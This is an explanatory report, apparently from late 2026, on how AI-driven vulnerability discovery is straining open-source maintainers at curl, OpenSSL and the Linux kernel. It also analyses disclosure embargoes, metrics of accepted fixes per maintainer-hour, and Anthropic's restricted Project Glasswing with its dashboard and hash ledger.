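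Nisimi now runs the search continuously and said that his results are "in the thousands". He gave this rough count in conversation, and a missing commit does not always leave an exploitable vulnerability, since the release may lack the faulty code or block the attack elsewhere. If even a small share are exploitable, though, they are easy targets for defenders as well, because somebody has already written and accepted the repair. The remaining work is to adapt it to the release, test it and publish a new version. A maintainer could do much of this with an ordinary coding model rather than a restricted one.

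### Madhavapeddy's argument about clues

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks attackers may not need the fix. He maintains software written in the programming language OCaml, including cohttp, a library for web servers and clients. In August 2026 he repaired a flaw in cohttp that let outsiders request files that should have been off limits, and he opened a public pull request (a proposed change that others can review). Madhavapeddy (2026) reports in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that within minutes his own web server was receiving requests that matched the flaw. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), this took about ten minutes, whereas in the past a release within a week or two would have been reasonable.

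Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from only a rough description. An embargo normally keeps the details secret but lets some information out. Users hear that an important update is coming, a chat channel mentions the affected component, or a vague commit appears. He argues that if an agent can find the flaw from any of these hints, the embargo no longer gives maintainers time, because an attacker could start before the patch is public.

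The timing of the requests to his server could be a coincidence, because automated scanners constantly try that type of attack on all sorts of websites, and he describes only one server and one flaw. The test with his agents supports the argument more directly, but he already knew that the flaw existed and could tell a correct answer from a false alarm. An attacker following a rumour would have to check every candidate.

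Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026). He argues that attackers can ask a model for flaws directly, without needing a hint, so confidentiality matters much less than it did. He adds that attackers, like maintainers, probably have trouble sorting real flaws from false ones. This second point is a reason to keep some secrecy. If sorting is the slow part, a public fix is very valuable to an attacker because a maintainer has already confirmed that the flaw is real.

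According to a reader's comment on *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), Madhavapeddy proposed developing fixes in private, shipping new versions continuously, and blocking attacks on the network while users wait for an update. The comment adds that he was using Claude and the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that he asked whether anyone at Project Glasswing could give the OCaml team access to the stronger model.

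### Publishing sooner or preparing longer

Some maintainers want to publish fixes at once, since attackers may already know of the flaw. Others want more time to prepare privately, so that packages are ready when the fix is published. The effect of this choice depends heavily on how quickly a user installs updates. Suppose a distribution needs seven days to prepare its package. One user installs it a day after it comes out, and another, like the hospital in the Log4j example, takes 180 days. The table shows how many days each user remains unprotected after attackers can learn of the flaw from public information.

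| | Published at once | Seven-day embargo that holds | Seven-day embargo that breaks after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who updates in 1 day | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| User who updates in 180 days | 187 | 180 | 185 |

A successful embargo removes almost 90% of the fast user's exposure but only 4% of the slow user's. Openwall applies similar reasoning in its membership rules, which exclude distributions that take very long to fix flaws because a week or two of warning would hardly help their users.

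If attackers already know about a flaw, immediate publication lets users protect themselves before a fixed package is available, for instance by switching off the affected component. Under an embargo, they don't know that they need to. This mostly helps organisations whose staff read advisories every day, and publishing immediately does not give maintainers more time for repairs. In the April discussion on oss-security, a developer who signed as Greg argued that dropping embargoes "doesn't help lighten the load or get fixes in place" (oss-sec, 2026). In his view, it adds interruptions because each public flaw becomes an emergency for the people downstream, which is very expensive.

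Frequent releases also leave slow users further behind. If a project publishes security fixes every week and a customer updates twice a year, the customer's copy can be 26 releases behind, and attackers can learn from each of those releases which flaws the copy still has. Updating to the current version is also a larger change and more likely to break something. For this reason CNCF, the Linux Foundation body that hosts the Kubernetes project, advises companies to always run recent versions, so that an urgent patch is a small change.

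Longer private preparation harms slow updaters less directly. They stay vulnerable to anyone who has found the flaw independently, and the risk of a leak grows with each week and each additional participant, as in PHP's case. If the flaw leaks, users who take months to update are exposed for longest. Enterprises are often among them. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for client software took more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

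A single organisation that controls both the code and the update can combine the two remedies. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship and then shipping it quickly, which would nearly close the part of the patch gap that Epoch AI exploited. Mozilla could do this, but fewer people would check the fix before release. It would be harder for the Linux kernel, because its developers review patches on public mailing lists and the distributions, not the kernel team, deliver most of the updates.

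Neither timetable helps the hospital much. Madhavapeddy's idea to block attacks on the network could help it more, since a filter in front of a web application can be installed in hours without changing the old software. But somebody has to write the filter from a description of the flaw, and such a filter would have been useless against Copy Fail, which attackers exploit from an account they already have on the machine.

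## curl, OpenSSL and the Linux kernel: more reports than maintainers can repair

Somebody has to check each vulnerability report and write the repair, and during 2026 reports began arriving faster than even well-run projects could handle them. The fullest record of this comes from the data-transfer tool curl, because its founder and leader, Daniel Stenberg, blogs about nearly every change in how the project handles security. Curl, which no company or foundation owns, runs in thirty billion installations by his rough estimate, including phones, cars, televisions and online services.

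### False reports at curl

In April 2019, curl began paying people who reported genuine vulnerabilities. HackerOne, a platform for receiving such reports, hosted this bug bounty, and a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty funded it. The program worked well for several years, and more than 15% of submissions turned out to be genuine. In 2025, the share fell below 5%.

One cause was what maintainers call AI slop: long, confident reports, written by chatbots, of flaws that did not exist. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote that slop made up about 20% of submissions to curl by July 2025, and he suspected that many of the other bad reports also involved AI. Each report occupied three or four of the seven members of curl's security team for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. One report in twenty described a genuine vulnerability, so the team worked 30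 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed. Stenberg works on curl full-time, but he wrote that his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it.

curl's bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports. He decided against charging a fee for each report, because international payments would create more work and the fee would put off some people with real findings. Money was probably not the only reason curl received so many reports. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties but received about as many reports as before, or slightly fewer, according to HackerOne's data.

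At the same time, curl moved its private reports from HackerOne to GitHub's free reporting form, and moved back on 1 March. GitHub emailed the full text of every report, which risked leaking it. The team also could not discuss a report without the reporter seeing the comments, or publish a false report clearly marked as false. Stenberg wondered how other projects managed with the form.

### Accurate reports, and more of them

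By the time curl returned to HackerOne, the reports had improved. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that April. Asked online what the project had done differently, he replied, under the name bagder (2026), "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The share of reports that proved to be vulnerabilities had recovered to around 16% (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *Copilot or Culprit*).

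In late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg spent almost all his days triaging reports and writing patches and advisories. He had already been working 50-hour weeks and was now working more than ever, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. Halfway to the next release, the team had confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Nearly all the flaws people were finding in curl were of low or medium severity.

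In July 2026 curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. The CVE programme, under which curl assigns its own identifiers, warned them that its rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws. Stenberg replied that the organisation above curl in the programme could step in if necessary, and it never had to. He said afterwards that the maintainers took holidays and reviewed features they had neglected for months. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no new company bought a support contract. He concluded that commercial users were not worried. Some may not have known they were using curl.

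The pause did not reduce the number of flaws in the code. On 15 September the team received its most serious report in years, about a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found the flaw with OSS Scanner, the company's service for scanning important open-source projects. Stenberg later reviewed the service in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The report included a complete test environment that reproduced the attack, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. The maintainers released the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 other vulnerabilities. They had brought the release forward by two weeks, but did not want to risk new mistakes by rushing it further.

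Twelve days later, curl stopped handling most vulnerabilities in private. Reporters must now post flaws of low or medium severity on the public issue tracker, and only more serious ones stay confidential. More than 90% of recent submissions are not serious enough to stay confidential. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit flaws, but outsiders can now help assess reports and check fixes. He had noticed that whenever curl published a set of fixes, people with AI tools immediately searched them for omissions and similar mistakes nearby, and he would rather they did this before a release.

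The new procedure was soon tested on 5 November, when OSS Scanner sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers judged five of them to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs at all, and the last report proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described. The model had therefore found something worth fixing in 41 cases but overstated the importance of most of them, though the maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when Stenberg described the episode.

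By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had paid for in nearly seven years. Stenberg says all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI. He objects when people tell him to ignore them as slop, because the flaws are real.

### OpenSSL, the kernel and Google's reward programme

OpenSSL is a library that programs use to encrypt their connections. Its team told Poireault (2026), for *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, that it used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70. Because the count includes enquiries, it measures how much the team has to read and answer, not how many flaws OpenSSL has.

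The Linux kernel has a particular problem with duplicate reports. Poireault reports that in May 2026 its founder, Linus Torvalds, said the private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. The list's privacy makes this worse, because researchers cannot check it for earlier reports of a flaw. Even when a duplicate is accurate and carefully written, someone still has to read it, recognise the flaw and reply. Stenberg warns people who report vulnerabilities that a team may already have seen the same flaw seven times.

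On 1 October 2026, Google paused submissions of product vulnerabilities, which are flaws in the software itself, to its reward programme for open-source software. Liu and colleagues attribute the pause to pressure from AI-assisted reports, and say that HackerOne had suspended some submissions in April for similar reasons. A pause saves staff time at first, but ending rewards may not keep the number of reports down for long. At curl, reports reached record levels within four months of the last bounty payment.

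### What 120,918 bug reports show

Stenberg and Torvalds describe reports sent privately to two projects, while Liu and colleagues examined public bug reports across many more. They randomly selected 100 projects from 376 popular, active ones on GitHub, added the Linux kernel, and collected every bug report from January 2024 to September 2026. A language model classified the 120,918 reports and the maintainers' replies, a second model repeated the work, and three reviewers settled the models' disagreements.

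Reports that visibly involved AI rose from 0.7% of the total in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026, while the overall number of reports in these public trackers stayed fairly stable. Most of the reports came from people who had run into a problem while using the software, whereas researchers usually send suspected vulnerabilities privately. The 8.3% is probably too low, because Liu and colleagues could count AI use only where the reporter mentioned it, the discussion revealed it or a maintainer suspected it.

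In most of the AI-involved reports, a person had found the bug and then used AI to investigate it or write it up. Maintainers confirmed these about as often as other reports from the same project and period. AI had found the bug in 396 reports, usually by reading source code, and 372 of those arrived in the first nine months of 2026. Maintainers confirmed only 26% of them. They never gave a clear verdict on 62%, and they replied to fewer than one in five of these reports within 30 days. When maintainers did reach a verdict, they confirmed 68% of the reports.

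This suggests that many reports of real bugs go unanswered. Liu and colleagues think maintainers have little reason to investigate a theoretical flaw that has not affected any user, especially if nobody can answer questions about it. Stenberg likewise finds that AI tends to report problems that no user has ever had.

The study also gives some idea of which uses of AI help. When reporters used it to reproduce a failure, the odds that maintainers would confirm the bug were 2.25 times as high. Using AI to write the report made no significant difference. However, maintainers rejected 24% of the reproducers (files or scripts that trigger a bug) that AI had visibly written, compared with 5% of the others. The 24% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 34 reproducers. Even in reports of confirmed bugs, maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the proposed fixes, whether or not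 AI was involved.

Liu and colleagues then followed their own advice. They found bugs by fuzzing with the help of AI, reran each reproducer on the latest version, and had a colleague check that the program was being used correctly. Of the 53 reports they submitted, maintainers accepted 37, rejected two and had not decided on the rest. These results are not quite comparable with the 26% above, because fuzzing produces an actual crash and reading code does not. But they do show how much checking a reporter can do before a maintainer has to get involved.

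### Accepted fixes per maintainer-hour

AI companies usually publish how many flaws their models have found. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* that this number leaves out most of the cost. They divide the work into five parts: generating candidate flaws with the model, validating them, proving their impact, preparing a repair, and the recipient's work of reviewing and releasing it. For a fix that a maintainer accepts, and leaving aside the proof of impact, which is not always necessary, their formula is:

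cost per accepted fix = (generation + validation + preparing the repair + review and release) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are genuine)

Somebody has to validate every candidate, including the false ones, but only real flaws incur the later costs. A cheaper model can therefore raise the cost of each fix if it produces more false candidates.

Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this with a campaign in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities. They assume that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to validate a report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, which puts validation at $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. They also assume that running the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, which adds $227 to $909 per vulnerability. Under these assumptions, checking the reports can easily cost as much as producing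 them.

Open-source maintainers often check vulnerability reports unpaid, whereas a company would budget for that work. An organisation that uses an AI model to search for vulnerabilities therefore saves money by sending maintainers unchecked findings. Pesoli and colleagues want that organisation to pay for validating the findings and preparing repairs, as well as for the search. They propose judging such work by the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour.

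This is a better measure than the number of findings, because false reports lower it and well-tested patches raise it. But it counts the repair of a trivial flaw the same as that of a serious one, so repairing the 41 problems that OSS Scanner found in curl could score well while protecting few users. It also depends on maintainers' hours, which hardly anyone records. Pesoli and colleagues ask organisations to start publishing maintainers' review time alongside their findings.

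### Whether maintainers need labour or a model

When Stenberg wrote about the pressure in May, he asked for money to pay more developers, not a better model. The curl project already scans its own code with the best tools it can get. Quincy Castro of Chainguard, which sells secured open-source software, told Poireault that banks had found vulnerabilities with frontier models but were not equipped to fix them. On this view, maintainers most need more hours of skilled work.

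An AI model could do some of the work of checking vulnerability reports if maintainers control it. CNCF recommends giving the model a new report and the project's threat model (a document stating which attacks the software should withstand), then asking which part of the threat model the reported flaw would violate. If it identifies a violation, the AI model can then try to reproduce the flaw.

A hypothetical project helps to compare the two positions. Its five maintainers have a combined 100 hours a month for security. They receive 40 distinct reports, each of which takes three hours to triage. Ten describe real flaws, and each repair takes eight hours to complete and release. The table shows how the maintainers' work, including time spent on false reports, changes under different assumptions.

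| Situation | Triage hours | Repair hours | Total hours needed | Accepted fixes per 100 maintainer-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 different reports, no fixes attached | 120 | 80 | 200 | 5.0 |
| 20 duplicates arrive as well | 180 | 80 | 260 | 3.8 |
| No duplicates; attached fixes halve the repair time | 120 | 40 | 160 | 6.3 |
| Attached fixes, and finders remove the false reports first | 30 | 40 | 70 | 14.3 |
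| No fixes attached; a model cuts triage to one hour per report | 40 | 80 | 120 | 8.3 |
| The model also halves the repair time | 40 | 40 | 80 | 12.5 |

In the first situation the team can do half the work, so it repairs five flaws a month and the backlog grows. Another 100 hours of skilled labour would solve the problem. Attaching a fix to every real flaw would not be enough, because the maintainers would still spend 120 hours finding out which reports are real. Having the finders check their reports makes the largest difference, and the maintainers don't need model access for it.

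Giving the maintainers a model would help a great deal, but if it only did triage, it would have to cut the time to half an hour per report before the team could keep up. Accurate reports are harder for curl to cope with than slop because the flaws they describe also have to be repaired. If 20 of the 40 reports were real, the team would need 280 hours without the model and 200 hours with one-hour triage, and most of that time would go to repair. If only two were real, as at curl in 2025, the team would need 136 hours without the model.

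Neither Stenberg nor Liu and colleagues measured whether a model can save two hours of triage per report, but there are good reasons to expect some saving. Among the rejected AI-involved reports that Liu and colleagues examined, maintainers said that 25% described intended behaviour and 23% were out of scope. A model that had read the project's documentation could catch many of these. It could probably recognise many duplicates too. Judging severity looks harder to delegate, given how OSS Scanner rated its findings in curl, and Stenberg notes that human reporters are bad at it too.

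Some maintainers have begun to use models in this way. Liu and colleagues found that AI was involved in 0.07% of the maintainers' replies they studied from 2024 and 3.4% of those from the first nine months of 2026, mostly to investigate code and suggest fixes. Bots wrote about two thirds of the AI-involved replies over the whole period, and five projects accounted for most of those in 2026. Projects that have someone to set up the tools may be benefiting first.

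Much of this doesn't require a restricted model. CNCF reports good results with widely available commercial models and considers getting started more important than the choice of model. However, it notes that a model may refuse to build an exploit. Maintainers sometimes need an exploit to find out whether a reported flaw is dangerous, and if the model refuses, they must write it by hand. Vetted access would help most with that step. CNCF also advises maintainers to think carefully about which provider they trust with details of unpublished flaws.

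Stenberg gives the most praise to curl's collaboration with the security company Aisle, which contributed its engineers' work as well as its AI tools. The engineers spent about a year searching curl with those tools, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group has found in curl. Aisle's employees also wrote several dozen changes to the code themselves. Stenberg is less sure about OSS Scanner, and wrote that curl may reconsider taking part if its findings remain as trivial as the first 45.

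## Project Glasswing: restricted access for chosen organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic said it did not plan to release the model to the public, and only organisations it chose could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic itself also ran the model on open-source code and sent the results to maintainers. Most of the published figures are about this work on open-source code.

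### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London explains that its ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. A user gives the model a program and a short instruction. The model reads the code, guesses where the program might fail, tests the guesses and returns a report with a working exploit.

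Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gave examples. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video library, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, it had combined several flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account.

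Attackers could use the same abilities, and Anthropic had no safeguards that would reliably stop them. These are hard to build because a maintainer testing a report and a criminal preparing an attack may ask for the same exploit. Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without protections.

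Mosk cites an exploit-building test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which Mythos Preview led with 57.2, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 40.7 and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 at 21.4. But if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimates, people could expect to download an equivalent of Mythos Preview by about October or November 2026.

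### Members and terms

Anthropic listed twelve launch partners, including itself. The others were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom and NVIDIA; the networking and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. IBM joined on 19 May.

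On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those that received access.

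Members may use the model only for defence, on their own systems and on open-source software. The June group had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all of its models.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which a project cannot use to pay a maintainer for reviewing a patch. It also donated $4 million to open-source foundations. After the credits run out, members pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

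At first the agreements also restricted what partners could say. Reuters reports in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) that partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared that attackers would target them. In May Anthropic told them that they could generally share findings, tools and code outside the programme, including with open-source maintainers, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms. This matters because a bank that scans its own systems also scans the libraries inside them, and upstream maintainers have to repair any vulnerabilities found there.

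Since then, Anthropic has moved towards giving more people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a user can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who can only request a scan and receive suggested patches has much less opportunity to do so. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan their own code in this way. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects. In October it announced that Glasswing's members would move into the highest-trust part of a wider vetting programme, called Specialized Access.

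### Using the model and receiving reports

A Glasswing member decides which code to scan and when, and can keep the results private while its staff work on them. Anthropic's 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that members had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model.

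For most of the projects it scanned, Anthropic chose the code, ran the model itself and sent reports to the maintainers. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, including wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. In wolfSSL, the model found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers did not need access to the model to receive that report, but without it they could not ask the model follow-up questions or use it to test their repair.

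Reports of Glasswing's success often mix two groups of findings. Members found the 10,000 flaws, mostly in their own software, and outsiders cannot check them yet. Anthropic's public dashboard covers only its scans of open-source projects.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) last updated that dashboard on 2 November. The table compares it with the first version, which Anthropic (2026) published on 22 May.

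| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 (8.3% of candidates) | 6,376 (16.8%) |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 (90.8% of those reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
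| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5%) |
| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4%) |

The two columns are not perfectly comparable, since the May figures cover only Mythos Preview and the November ones include other Claude models.

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model recorded, before anyone checked it. The firms concentrate on the candidates that look most serious, so the 94.2% figure can't be applied to all 37,966 to conclude that Claude found almost 36,000 real flaws. The firms also count a flaw as confirmed even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

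The 5,087 reports include some flaws that are not among the 6,009 confirmed ones. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws went to maintainers through an outside firm, leaving 4,147 that did not. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

The other 3,225 reports, or 63% of the total, went to maintainers without the same independent check, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. In May it said it sent unchecked findings only when maintainers asked for them, but the November dashboard gives a maintainer's request as only one of the reasons. This may help explain why the share of reports that maintainers acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, since maintainers who ask for reports are more likely to answer them.

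The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled between May and November, but the number of unpatched flaws nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Over those months Anthropic counted 3,491 more reports and 532 more patches, or almost seven reports for every patch.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that its policy then allowed, some maintainers had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is now much weaker, because all 1,596 reports from May were more than five months old by November. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, only 39% of the reports would have been patched.

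The second reason still applies. When a maintainer publishes no advisory, Anthropic looks for the fix by scanning the project's code with Claude. This can miss some fixes, and there is no estimate of how many. Advisories are not much help in counting patched flaws either. Anthropic lists 733 identifiers, which is more than the number of patched flaws, because one flaw can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory, and either can exist before there is a patch.

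The evidence for overload is more direct. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. In May, Anthropic wrote that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. At that point maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs it had reported, so the average covers only the quickest repairs and leaves out the 455 bugs that were still open.

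The November totals would have been higher if Anthropic had not removed duplicates. Anthropic explains in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of its reports described the same bug as another of its reports. It stopped counting these duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn, so three of the totals are lower than they were on 2 October. The correction makes the number of flaws more accurate, but it also leaves out some of the maintainers' work, because a maintainer who received the same bug twice still had to read both reports.

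A patch counts once the maintainer has released it. As with Log4j, users may not install it for months or years.

### How outsiders can check a secret finding

Anthropic cannot publish the details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers, but if it publishes nothing, outsiders have to trust its numbers. Its partial solution is a public ledger of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a document. The same document always gives the same hash, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text.

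1. Anthropic writes a structured record of the finding, including the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It publishes only the record's hash and a date.
2. After it has told the maintainer, it adds the finding's status, its severity ratings and the date of discovery.
3. When the disclosure period ends, it reveals the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the whole record.
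4. Anyone can then calculate the record's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger. If they match, Anthropic has not changed the record in the meantime.

On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, more than the 5,087 reported flaws, because it also includes findings that Anthropic plans to report, has withdrawn or has marked as duplicates. The hashes of withdrawn and duplicate findings stay in the ledger, so Anthropic cannot quietly delete its mistakes.

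The ledger is weaker evidence of dates, because the date beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was first published. An outsider who saved a copy in June can prove that its entries existed by then, but has to take Anthropic's word for any earlier date. A matching hash also doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, so someone still has to reproduce it.

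### Criticism of the figures

In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, complained in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had not updated the ledger since its launch almost three weeks earlier. The ledger listed 27 repaired flaws, although the dashboard mentioned 88 published advisories. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them. The ledger also omitted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the only CVE that Anthropic had named when it announced the model.

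Garrity also estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to report its remaining candidates at its pace until then. This figure is rough, because Anthropic has since sped up and some candidates will turn out to be false. But his worry about the delay was reasonable, since other people with similar tools can find the same flaws before Anthropic reports them.

After Anthropic updated the ledger at the end of August, Garrity (2026) compared the numbers again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws and the ledger showed 202. The separate lists of CVEs and advisories did not match the main ledger either. Timing could explain part of the gap between the dashboard and the ledger, if Anthropic counted patches before it was ready to reveal the flaws, but it would not explain why lists of already published CVEs disagreed.

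Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more useful to maintainers. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. The curl team had the same experience with its 45 findings from OSS Scanner. Garrity also found 18 flaws that were already patched when Anthropic reported them to the maintainers.

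He was less convincing when he questioned Anthropic's true-positive rate, then 91.4%, because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than repaired ones. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because it has edited the details and created a new hash, and the rate covers only findings that outside firms reviewed. A finding can also be a real bug and still not be worth a maintainer's time. Garrity recalls that of Mythos Preview's five findings in curl, three were false, one was a bug with no effect on security and one was a vulnerability.

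In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) made a broader objection. He called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One reader replied that Schneier could not know this without the data he was asking for. The government tests that Mosk cites also contradict him, at least for building exploits.

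The low number of patches is less surprising given that maintainers at curl and the Linux kernel could not keep up with accurate reports either. Several readers suggested this explanation to Schneier at the time. His complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic has to hide unrepaired flaws, and it has answered some of the criticism by updating the ledger, whose list of CVEs included the missing FreeBSD flaw by November. But it could publish much more without helping attackers. For example, it could show how many of each month's reports have led to a patch, which would let readers see whether maintainers are catching up without revealing anything about a particular flaw.

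### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

Until the end of 2026, Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw's details. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. If the patch comes out earlier, Anthropic may disclose the flaw then. It generally waits 30 days after the patch, instead of 45, before publishing full technical details.

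Maintainers can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of another seven. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator and publishes when the deadline passes. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of how serious a flaw is. Maintainers often rate flaws lower than Claude does, so many will be able to claim 45 days instead of 30.

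One argument for shorter deadlines, as for shorter embargoes, is that somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime. A deadline also pushes companies to make repairs they would otherwise put off.

It is less clear that a volunteer can work three times as fast. Curl took 29 days to release the fix for the serious flaw that OSS Scanner found. PHP took 58 days for the one that Wiz reported, which would have been too long even with the extension. A volunteer with three hours a week for security has about 13 hours in 30 days. If triage takes three hours and a repair eight, as in the hypothetical project in the previous section, 13 hours is enough for one real flaw. The 680 projects in Anthropic's count have received an average of 7.5 reports each, though not all at once.

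For such a maintainer, Anthropic's promise to pace its reports may matter more than the length of the deadline. The company says it tries to agree on a rate the maintainer can sustain before it sends many findings to one project. Each deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report, so a volunteer who agrees to one report a month can meet a 30-day deadline. The disadvantage is that nobody repairs the remaining flaws while they wait in Anthropic's queue. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt from pacing.

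The policy also says that a human security researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding before Anthropic reports it. The dashboard shows that most reports went out without an outside firm's check, which is hard to reconcile with the policy unless Anthropic's own staff reviewed them. Where possible, Anthropic includes a candidate patch and offers to help finish it. If it does this consistently, maintainers will have less of the repair to do themselves.

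### What changed at the firms with access

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, is the most careful attempt so far to measure how access affected Glasswing's members. He collected 177,104 vulnerabilities made public since January 2024 and matched them to the companies whose products they affected. His treated group consists of the twelve launch partners and IBM.

These organisations might have published more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos Preview, so Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo, which could not get the model at any point. He measured how much disclosures changed at the members between October 2025 and September 2026, and subtracted the change at the Chinese firms. This method assumes that disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Glasswing. They did follow similar paths in the months before the launch, and when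 Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

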